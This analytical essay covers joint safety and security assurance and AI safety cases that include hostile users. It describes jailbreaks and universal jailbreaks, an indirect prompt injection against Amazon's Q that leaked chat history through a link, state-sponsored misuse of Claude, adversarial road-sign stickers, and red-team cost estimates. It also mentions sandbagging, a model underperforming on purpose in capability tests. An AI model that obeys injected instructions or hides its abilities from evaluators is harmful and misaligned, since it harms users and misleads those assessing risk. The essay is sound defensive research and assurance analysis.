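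Johnson and Kelly's 2019 paper lists the benefits they expected from their framework but reports no trial of it. In March 2025, a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a non-profit network of safety professionals, published guidance on through-life co-assurance that applies the framework. The group considered this guidance necessary because existing documents required safety and security to interact but gave little help with structuring a joint argument. Later in 2025, the club's Security Informed Safety Working Group was still developing guidance on trading safety risks against security risks and on risks that emerge during operation.

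Teams can also use a lighter version of the same idea, agreeing on the exchange points without sharing a database. Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development* sets out principles under which teams identify these points in advance and state how confident they are in each result. "Probably secure, but we tested only the remote connection" is much more useful to a safety engineer than "passed".

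### One analysis of how control can fail

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, start from the system instead of from attackers. They ask which states make the system vulnerable to a loss, and how its structure allows those states to occur. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends Leveson's earlier safety analysis, which was based on systems theory.

The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths from a burst reactor. They draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then ask when each command could be dangerous, as in the combined analysis of emergency braking. At the reactor, the shutdown controller might fail to open the vents. Finally, they look for possible causes of each failure. For example, the controller might receive a normal temperature reading from a hot reactor because the sensor has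 failed or someone has forged its signal.

A single requirement can then deal with both causes. If the controller also opens the vents when the pressure gets too high, a false temperature reading is no longer enough to burst the vessel. The analysts can write this requirement without knowing who might forge the signal or how often.

They do need to know something about attackers to decide whether the measure is sufficient, because a capable intruder could forge the pressure reading too. STPA-Sec identifies the dangerous situation but not the effort required to create it. Lisova and colleagues note that the method doesn't deal with confidentiality or help analysts examine how protections weaken over time. Johnson and Kelly cite a 2016 trial on a car system, which found that STPA-Sec worked best early in design and could not by itself meet all the needs of joint assurance.

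STPA-Sec can therefore be used with either of the other two designs, because it produces scenarios and requirements that a company can put into one merged case or two linked ones. For a small device like the pump, with a few engineers who know each other, a merged case is probably simpler. A large plant with frequent patches and separate departments would probably do better with linked cases, as long as somebody checks that information passes between them.

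### A door that must open and stay shut

Whichever design a company chooses, some safety and security requirements will conflict. For example, an emergency door has to let people out in a fire and keep intruders out at all times. Nigam and colleagues write this as two rules: the door is unlocked if the building detects a fire, and locked if nobody has identified themselves with a card, code or fingerprint.

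To find such conflicts among hundreds of requirements, they first look for rules that mention the same signal, here the one that controls the lock. A logic program then checks whether the rules can contradict each other. It found that they do in one situation, when there is a fire and nobody has identified themselves. Nigam and colleagues suggest changing the security rule so that the door locks only if there is no identification and no fire.

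The two rules no longer contradict each other, and saving lives takes priority over preventing burglary. But the change also gives a burglar a way in. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) mentions that intruders can trigger a fire alarm to release a safety lock. The building's security now depends partly on the fire detector, and a security engineer who read only the lock's requirements would not know that.

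Kolb and colleagues modelled a similar door in many notations. In one, the safety and security rules could both hold only if a fire and a burglary never happened at the same time. They call this assumption unrealistic, and a burglar can make it false by starting a fire.

A better solution is to lock the door only from the outside, because people inside need to get out and the burglar needs to get in. Many emergency doors have a bar on the inside that releases the latch and no handle on the outside, so they can stay locked from the street during a fire. The logic program couldn't find this solution because the two rules treat "locked" as a single condition and its signals don't distinguish exit from entry.

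Some of the conflict between security and fire safety remains. An employee can open the door for an accomplice, although a door alarm would help. Firefighters may need to enter from the street. In a museum, the exit also gives thieves a way out. The designers might delay the door's release for a few seconds so that guards can respond, but each second could matter in a fire. Someone with authority over both risks has to choose the delay, and the safety case should record who chose it and why.

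### A patch that arrives before the tests

Suppose the maker of the reactor's shutdown controllers announces a weakness that lets intruders alter the program, and issues a patch the same day. The safety case relies on tests of the old program, and testing the new one will take six weeks. The owner can either install the patch at once and run a program that those tests don't cover, or keep running the tested program for six weeks while attackers know about its weakness.

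Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance the patch contains a fault that stops both channels from working, and that only the full tests would reveal it. If the reactor overheats 0.1 times a year, installing the patch untested adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents a year until the tests are finished. Waiting is safer only if attacks through the weakness would burst the vessel less than once in 1,000 years. The earlier example assumed that attacks in general would burst it about that often, and publishing a weakness presumably makes them more frequent. On these figures the owner should probably install the patch. Longer tests would increase the difference in risk between the two choices but would not change which is safer.

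The owner can do better still by patching one channel and leaving the other unpatched until the tests are finished. If the patch is faulty, the old channel still works on 99 demands out of 100, so the fault adds only 0.00001 accidents a year. An intruder who uses the weakness can alter only the old channel, and the patched one still shuts the reactor down about 98% of the time. This approach requires channels that can run different versions of the program, and it doesn't help against an intruder who has a password for both.

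Another option is to block the attack without changing the controllers. Sprint did this for the recalled Jeeps when it closed the long-range connection. The cars' software stayed the same, so earlier tests of it still applied.

Engineers can also shorten the tests if they know what the patch changes. Nigam and colleagues argue that a small change to a system should need only a small change to its assessments. In their airbag example, engineers add a check to prevent an intruder from setting off the airbag. They must then examine whether the check could stop the airbag from working in a crash, but they don't have to repeat the rest of the assessment. At the reactor, engineers would retest how quickly the controller responds but could keep the existing calculation of the vents' capacity. Shortening the tests this way depends on the supplier describing the patch accurately.

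The safety case can state in advance who may approve a patch that hasn't been fully tested, which short tests must come first, and how long the plant may run before the full tests are finished, so that staff don't have to start discussing these questions during a weekend emergency.

### Evidence that expires

Security evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the controller. The feasibility rating for the forged brake command, for example, went out of date once someone had a working tool. But the calculation of how much the vents can carry stays valid as long as the vents and the chemistry stay the same.

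Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing a safety case's claims about the future over several time bands. The safety case's author could give each piece of security evidence an expiry date and list the events that would make it expire sooner. A report that testers failed to break into the controller might count for a year, or until anyone announces a weakness in that model of controller. Someone has to watch for such announcements and tell the people responsible for the safety case.

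When evidence expires, the claim it supported may still be true, but nobody has a current reason to believe it. The safety case should include a rule for what happens then, because otherwise the expiry date may have no effect. For example, the plant might disconnect remote maintenance until new tests are ready.

### How well researchers have tested the methods

There are many methods for combining safety and security but little evidence about which work best. Lisova and colleagues searched for studies published from 2012 to 2017 and reduced 13,711 search results to 33 relevant papers. They classified how each paper tested its method:

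| Type of validation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Case study | 15 |
| Worked example | 12 |
| Conceptual sketch only | 5 |
| Empirical study | 1 |

Even the 15 case studies are limited evidence that the methods work, because inventors can usually make a method work on a system they chose themselves. Lisova and colleagues point out that unsuccessful methods may never get published. Only five of the 33 papers came from industry. The review also found that the methods generally neglected how security changes over time, so they offer little help with an urgent patch.

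Twenty-six of the papers analysed safety and security jointly, and seven analysed them separately and then combined the results. However, Johnson and Kelly reported in 2019 that no method for joint analysis had been widely adopted.

Kolb and colleagues reviewed work up to 2020 and compared 14 ways of modelling safety and security together. They found no large case studies of the combined methods, although large studies exist for safety and for security separately. Researchers had tried a few of the methods on medium-sized systems such as an oil pipeline. None of the 14 introduced a new way to measure how safety and security affect each other, and Kolb and colleagues concluded that these interactions are "still ill-understood".

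More recent publications mostly offer guidance. The British government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) states that there had been no examples of tools or practice for integrating safety and human factors (how people interact with a system) with its "Secure by Design" approach. The project behind it set out to build and evaluate an example. A companion page, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors* (2025), recommends that project teams pass on requirements that fall outside their scope instead of dropping them. That is good advice for anyone writing a scope exclusion, but one example can't show that the approach is better than others.

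No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the methods by having comparable teams work on the same system and recording what each method finds and how long it takes. A company could run a small version itself by planting ten weaknesses in a test copy of the shutdown system, five of them dangerous to people, and counting how many of those five reach the safety engineers.

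## Whether an AI safety case can exclude hostile users

Suppose a company writes a safety case for its general-purpose chatbot. The top claim is that the chatbot doesn't give anyone substantial help in causing serious harm. To keep the argument manageable, the company wants to limit the safety case's scope to exclude users who deliberately seek harmful help.

A hostile user is someone with ordinary access to a system who tries to make it cause or assist harm. The intruder at the reactor had to find a way into the plant's network, but a hostile user only has to open an account. To defend against hostile users, companies train the model (the program that writes the answers) to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful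 requests.

Four premises count against the exclusion:

1. Attacks reach the chatbot through the same channel as ordinary requests.
2. A widely used system will have some hostile users.
3. Hostile users search for failures, so the average failure rate in tests doesn't limit how often they succeed.
4. The chatbot can help someone harm other people even though nothing in it is broken.

### Attacks that arrive as ordinary text

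A plant owner can keep strangers away from the shutdown controller because only a few people need to send it commands. A public chatbot is useful only if strangers can send it text, and a chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question.

The attacker may also be someone other than the user. Many AI systems read web pages, emails and documents on a user's behalf, and anyone who writes that content can hide instructions in it. The model may then follow those instructions as if the user had given them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration against Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses. Hidden instructions made Q produce a link that would have sent the user's chat history to the attacker if the user clicked on it. Because the user was the victim, a company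 could vet all its users and still miss the attacker.

Attackers used to type database commands into web forms that asked for a name, and programmers largely stopped this by keeping commands separate from data. Developers of language models are trying to do the same by training models to ignore instructions in documents. But a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate them.

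The premise fails for systems with a narrow input. A model that receives only temperature readings gives nobody a place to type a request.

### A few people among a billion

If the chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million is hostile, it has 1,200 hostile users. Nobody knows the real proportion, but even one in 100 million would mean 12. The reactor's owner could reasonably wonder whether anyone would attack in the next century, but the chatbot's owner can't. The chatbot's owner can also count the attempts it detects, though not the ones it misses.

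In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers presented their requests as legitimate security testing, and Anthropic closed their accounts after detecting them. Some outside specialists complained that the report gave too few technical details for its claims to be checked. If the report is broadly right, the attackers were hostile users, and the organisations they broke into had no part in the conversations.

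One objection is that not every system is open to everyone. OpenAI reserves some of GPT-5.6's riskier cybersecurity functions for people and organisations whose identity it has checked, according to its system card for the model (2026), a public report on the model's risks and safeguards. With 10,000 verified users and the same rate of one hostile user in a million, the expected number of hostile users is only 0.01.

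The rate of hostile users probably wouldn't stay the same, because a service that helps find weaknesses in software attracts criminals more than one that corrects grammar. If one verified user in 5,000 were hostile, there would be two among 10,000. Criminals can also steal a verified user's account, which is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security. Identity checks are still very useful, because they reduce the number of hostile users and make the rest easier to trace.

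### Searching for the failure

A fault that ordinary use triggers one time in a million may work every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. Qi and colleagues use this to explain why safety and security specialists measure risk differently. For an AI model, the two measures are roughly

average harm = Σ p(x) × h(x)

worst-case harm = max h(x)

The average harm is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible inputs x, where p(x) is the probability that a user sends x and h(x) is the harm that follows. Suppose one odd phrasing gets a dangerous answer and turns up once in a million ordinary messages. It adds very little to the average, but a hostile user who knows the phrasing can use it in every message. According to Qi and colleagues, developers usually train models to refuse by reducing the average harm over a large collection of harmful requests that testers have written. That works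 well for requests like the ones in the collection.

A hostile user who doesn't know the phrasing can keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If all 1,200 hostile users make 1,000 attempts each, about 760 of them succeed at least once.

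For a 95% chance that all 1.2 million attempts fail, each attempt would need to have about a one in 23 million chance of success. By the 3/N rule used earlier for events that nobody has observed, the company would need around 70 million test attempts without a success to show this. Its testers would also have to be as inventive as the attackers.

Real attempts aren't independent. A request that failed once will probably fail again if the user repeats it word for word, so 63% is too high. But attackers also learn from their failures, and one who finds a working phrasing can pass it on to the other 1,199.

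The company can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts. If each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of closure, an attacker's chance of succeeding before the account is closed is only about 9%, however patient they are. An attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another, has about a 61% chance, so closing accounts works well only if new ones are hard to get. This is a good reply to the claim that persistent attackers always win, but a company that gives it has already included hostile users in its safety case.

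### How long safeguards last under expert testing

OpenAI argues in the same system card that a single harmful answer usually achieves little. In its threat model for biological weapons, it assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals and account bans would hinder the attack. It expects a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Testers therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which save the attacker from finding a new jailbreak for each request.

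The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests, including some in which the institute's experts posed as attackers. The experts found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they tested, and the answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The time they needed varied widely. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Two systems are too few to establish a trend. Companies also defend against biological misuse more heavily than most other kinds. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A safety case that cites the longer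 time should therefore specify which requests that time applies to.

The institute also found that more capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the company had put into them. This is encouraging because companies can improve their safeguards if they choose to, but it also means that evidence about one company's model is of little use in judging another's.

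More recent tests had similar results. According to OpenAI, the institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and learned immediately which messages it had flagged. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

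In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000.

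The two results are compatible, because the institute's testers had much better access. FAR.AI's result shows only that FAR.AI could not find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 for less than $14,000, but an author who had seen only that result might have written that none exists. The narrower finding is close to the measure of attackers' effort that Littlewood and colleagues wanted, and it is more informative than a pass. A safety case could then include an assessment of who would spend more than $14,000.

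In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These averages are easy to misread, because a persistent user might need only a few attempts to get past the refusals, though filters and account checks would also have to fail.

The business magazine Raconteur reports a much larger exercise, in which 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model proved vulnerable, although only about one attempt in 29 worked if each harmful behaviour counts as one successful attempt.

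### Harm with nothing broken

When a chatbot gives a poisoner a clear and correct answer, its only fault is that it helped someone it shouldn't have. No part has malfunctioned, and the poisoner hasn't altered anything. The person harmed may never have used a chatbot.

Many people would reply that the poisoner is responsible. Knife makers and carmakers don't have to show that nobody will use their products to attack people. American law may partly support this view. Qi and colleagues suggest that a company with no safeguards could be liable for harm its model causes, but that a court might not treat the company as a cause of the harm if it followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. They add that the industry has no settled best practice, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

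But as with the intruder at the reactor, blaming the user does not make the safety case's claim true. The company could change the claim to "the chatbot doesn't give dangerous answers to people who aren't looking for them". That is a good claim, similar to a knife maker's claim that the blade won't come off the handle.

Society controls some tools more strictly than knives. Sellers of explosives, for example, often have to check their customers, because a single customer can kill many people. Whether a chatbot is more like a knife or an explosive depends on how much it adds to what a hostile user could do anyway, and a weak model may add very little.

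Qi and colleagues describe critics who say that when someone jailbreaks a model into explaining how to build a bomb, the answer is usually naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that a failed safeguard is a security failure in its own right, and that studying such failures now will help when models become more dangerous. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't refute the critics about a particular safety case, since a company could show that its safeguards fail and that the failures are harmless.

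It has become harder to show that the strongest models give novices no information they couldn't find for themselves. In a UK AI Security Institute study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean about 34% in the AI group. Writing a feasible plan is much less than carrying it out, but the result is still evidence against the claim that these models don't help novices.

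A related objection is that a hostile user who meets a refusal can switch to an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Users can easily undo such a model's refusal training and switch off its filters. The institute reported in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. So the objection may hold for help that open models can already give, but not for help that only the newest closed models can give. Even a delay of a few months could be valuable if people use it to prepare.

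### Joining AI safety and security, or keeping them apart

The dispute over hostile users is partly about which specialists should deal with them. Qi and colleagues want AI risk management to explicitly include both safety and security, however people define the terms. They fear that one group will use "AI safety" to include attackers, while policymakers used to the narrower meaning will leave attackers out. The confusion could also affect treaties, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security.

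Safety work sometimes leaves attackers out of its scope. The US National Science Foundation's research programme on safe machine learning excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". A different US agency was paying for research on such attacks, so this may have been a sensible division of work. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in a technical report on one of Meta's language models. These counts are weak evidence that the report neglected attackers, since developers often discuss hostile users under the heading of safety.

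Medical devices are a better example. A general duty to manage risk was evidently not enough to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. US regulators already had risk management rules for these devices, but they had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, prefer to keep the two fields separate and distinguish them by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resisting intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. For example, a chatbot has a safety problem if it gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training, and a security problem if it writes malicious code because an attacker has got past its filters. They argue that clear boundaries help researchers choose the right tools and help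 funders see what they are paying for.

Lin and colleagues also want companies to manage the two kinds of risk together, so this division doesn't support leaving hostile users out altogether. They disagree with Qi and colleagues less than the titles of the two papers suggest.

The intent-based definitions don't clearly classify the harm when a hostile user simply asks for dangerous information. If a chatbot answers a poisoner's plain question, the harm isn't clearly a safety matter, because it is intended, or a security matter, because the poisoner hasn't attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations. Treating the harm as unintended because the developer didn't intend it would make jailbreaks safety matters too.

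Lin and colleagues list content filters among the tools of safety but treat getting past a filter as a breach of security. This division also creates a practical difficulty, because a company that organised its teams this way would have one team building the filter and another dealing with people who try to get past it. That can work, as it can at a chemical plant, if the second team reports its results to the first.

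### Altered road signs

Somebody puts a few stickers on a speed limit sign. People passing by still see 30, but a car reads 80. The car's camera works, the program runs as its designers wrote it, and nobody has broken into the car's network, so it isn't obvious which of the industry's standards covers this misreading.

ISO 26262 probably doesn't cover attacks by hostile users. Its hazard analysis concerns failures of electrical and electronic systems, as *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains, and a hostile user can cause harm without any such failure.

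ISO 21448 looks much more promising. The 2022 edition, quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), aims at the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of an object detector that misclassifies an object, as the car does with the sign.

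Excluding hostile users from a safety case is difficult because it makes the scope depend on motive. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake for them. It describes ISO 21448, then still a draft, as covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excluding "antagonistic attacks", and therefore leaves security out. On that reading, ISO 21448 applies when a car misreads a road sign because of mud or ivy, but not when it does so because of stickers that a hostile person put there. It presumably also applies when a child put the stickers there as decoration, although the car may make the same mistake.

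ISO/SAE 21434 is better suited to deliberate attacks. Analysts using it could list "someone alters a road sign" as a threat scenario, and they would probably rate the attack as highly feasible. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher point out in *Impact of security on safety* that an adversary could buy the target vehicle and practise on it. An attack by an expert with a month and an ordinary printer would score about 10 on the scale applied earlier to the forged brake command, where any score up to 13 means high feasibility.

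But the standard relies on analysts to think of signs. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) excludes specific attacks from its scope and uses the improvement process of ISO 21448 to study what happens when an attacker deceives a car's sensors. This seems a good way to combine security work with work on performance limits, because the security team is better at imagining what people might do to a sign, and the engineers who work on performance limits are better at making the car handle it. If neither team takes the lead, a carmaker could follow all three standards without making anyone responsible for stickers on signs.

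Tests on real cars suggest that the threat is genuine but uneven. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system, using speed limit signs altered in ways that people were less likely to notice. Most other research at the time used academic models instead of the systems in cars on sale.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of these attacks on commercial systems. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they didn't work well on others, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have recognised. Stickers meant to hide a stop sign from such a system have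 to work from the moment the car could first read the sign, while a fake sign may need to be recognised only once.

The low overall rate is less reassuring for a safety case than it looks, because an attacker can buy the model of car that the stickers fool and ignore the rest. The memory still protects against hidden signs, and the safety case should record this, since an engineer who didn't know it might remove the memory in an update.

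Stickers that mislead only machines could stay up for months, because people might not notice and report them as they would a missing stop sign. They could also mislead every passing car that runs the same software. These differences are a reply to another possible objection, that vandals have always been able to mislead human drivers by turning a signpost round.

### Where the exclusion remains defensible

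The safety cases for some AI systems can exclude hostile users. A model that predicts valve wear at a reactor might accept only sensor readings and return a single number, so nobody could ask it for anything. Someone could still falsify the readings, so the safety case should delegate that problem to whoever protects the plant's network and include their evidence.

It is less certain whether a safety case can exclude hostile users when a closed system has a text box. Fifty doctors who use a model to summarise their own notes are unlikely to include anyone who means harm. But if the model also reads letters from outside the hospital, anyone who writes to the hospital can include instructions to the model. The safety case could reasonably exclude attacks by doctors if the hospital's other controls on staff are good, but not attacks through letters.

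A company can also leave hostile users out of its safety case if its model is too weak to help them. It should test this with the safeguards switched off, since a jailbreak may get around them. The evidence would need an expiry date, because people may later connect the model to better tools or find better ways of using it.

A company with a powerful public chatbot can still write a safety case about accidents alone, such as wrong medical advice. It would have to state that limit in the top claim and name the team responsible for handling hostile users, and it couldn't use the case to show that the chatbot as a whole is acceptably safe.

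Excluding hostile users is hardest to defend for a powerful open-weight model. The developer can't close anyone's account or repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the safety case has to assume that hostile users will remove the safeguards.

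## AI safety cases that model an attacker

A company that has to include hostile users in its safety case has two main arguments available. It can argue that the model is too weak to give them meaningful help, or that safeguards mean getting help takes more effort than most of them will put in. Researchers have published a detailed example of each argument, and in both the attackers are people who use the model.

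### Arguing that the model cannot help

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to cyberattacks. Their top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for such models.

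Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, the company instead promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the model offline in an emergency. They admit that the harm may come before anyone notices, and that companies have strong incentives not to shut down their own products.

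For conventional attacks, the company lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a data analyst with no security training who looks for weaknesses in a power grid's computers. Goemans and colleagues define seven grades of attacker, from a disgruntled worker with no technical skills and at most $1,000 to a state that spends up to $1 billion on one operation. An AI model gives "uplift" if it lets an attacker perform as well as someone from a higher grade. For the data analyst, the next grade up is an apprentice with one to three years of experience in cybersecurity.

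The company only has to test the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but AI models can be good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones, so the company has to justify its choice of which risk models to test.

Testers can't attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Suppose unaided analysts solve 10 out of 100 exercises and apprentices, the next grade up, solve 30. If analysts who use the model solve 14, the result supports the claim that the model can't raise them to the apprentice grade, but the claim fails if they solve 35.

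The company also has to show that the exercises predict success in real attacks, and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Testers might reword their requests, give the model better tools, or train it further on examples of successful attacks. A state may have better examples than the testers do, such as a secret collection of software weaknesses. The model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. They recommend setting the threshold low enough that a modest underestimate does no harm. They also recommend having outsiders check the choice of exercises, since a company in a hurry to release a model might pick exercises the model does badly at.

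Defining uplift by grades leaves out the number of attacks. If a model lets one expert attack fifty hospitals in the time it used to take to attack one, the expert stays in the same grade. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further research.

### Cyber results from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to write the template, warned in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

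The argument no longer seems to work for cyberattacks when applied to the strongest models. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models may have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework, and covers models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, listed in OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, drops the "may" and says the model has critical capabilities.

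A company can't plausibly claim that such a model is unable to help a data analyst. Safeguards may still prevent the model from helping, but that is a different argument. The company can still argue inability for weaker models, as long as it retests them when people find better ways to use them.

The institute also expects arguments about safeguards to rely on some inability claims, such as the claim that the model can't intentionally cause harm. That claim, too, is harder to support for models that can carry out cyberattacks without human help.

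### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with an assistant that would meaningfully help attackers if it had no safeguards. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The top claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which the company could measure in deaths per year.

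The hypothetical company uses the usual refusal training, filters and account checks. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it updates the model and filters every 24 hours to block new ones.

To measure how well this works, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the route. Testers then try to get the information using any wording they like, starting with the requests that seem easiest. The company grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled over time.

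Closing testers' accounts would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the company tells testers when it would have closed an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The next step converts time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) the probability density of the time t that a novice will spend on an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after that time. The expected damage per year is

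R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The company calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, and the company compares this added risk with its threshold.

It can't observe p(t) for the safeguarded assistant, so it derives this from estimates for the assistant without safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs extra time E(r) to get r requests past the safeguards, then

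p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

With safeguards, the novice gets the same help from the model, but later. The delay reduces risk in this calculation because some novices give up before they have enough help.

### The calculation with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose ten novices make an attempt each year. Eight stop after 30 days and the other two after 180 days. Each successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average.

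| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 180 days | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 0.02 |

The last row comes from the testers' results. Suppose a novice makes two requests a day, and testers needed an extra 2.5 days for each answer. Sixty answers then take 180 days instead of 30, so the chance of success after 180 days is only 1%. A novice who stops after 30 days has ten answers, as many as they would get in five days without safeguards, which is too few to succeed.

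The assistant therefore adds 270 deaths a year without safeguards and 10 with them. If the threshold is 20, the company can release the assistant only with the safeguards.

The result is sensitive to the testers' performance. If real attackers need half as much extra time as the testers, those who persist for 180 days get about 103 answers, or 51 days' worth. Their chance of success is then about 2.3%, assuming that the chance without safeguards rises steadily between 30 and 180 days. At that rate, the assistant adds about 36 deaths a year, well above the threshold.

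The number of attempts matters just as much, since twice as many attempts would double the added deaths. Littlewood and colleagues could set aside the problem of the missing frequency, but Clymer and colleagues need a figure and rely on experts' estimates. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

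They seem to be right when a company wants to compare safeguards. In the example, the safeguards make the added risk 27 times smaller regardless of how many people try or how many people each successful attempt kills. But whether the remaining risk is below the threshold depends directly on the guesses for both numbers.

### Whether the testers resemble attackers

Clymer and colleagues require testers who are more competent on average than the novices and have at least as many resources. They want contractors to earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and to own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Members of the public can also take part for rewards.

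Tests still differ from real attacks. Testers can't lawfully steal someone's account, so experts have to estimate how much time a stolen account would save an attacker. The company may also replace the most dangerous requests with safer ones, to avoid teaching testers how to make a weapon. It then has to show that its safeguards block both kinds of request equally well.

A novice with $30,000 might also buy a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreak below $14,000 for the two strongest models it tested, and the novice's budget is more than twice that. The hypothetical company tries to buy jailbreaks on the black market itself once they become cheap enough for a novice, but a seller could presumably sell the same jailbreak to someone else too.

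A more important limit is that the case covers only novices. A separate claim is that the assistant can't raise the risk above the threshold in any other way, and the evidence for it is experts' assessment of capability tests. If the assistant saved a trained biologist six months, the testers' curves might reveal little about it, because the biologist would need different answers and perhaps fewer of them. Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

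### A jailbreak that spreads

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, any novice can use it without having to find it themselves. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices still needed time for the rest of the attempt. The company promises to correct the problem within a month of identifying it, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant.

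That leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak. If it circulates privately for ten weeks before the company finds out, a response that takes a full month comes too late. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to keep working after release and to search social media and black markets for new methods.

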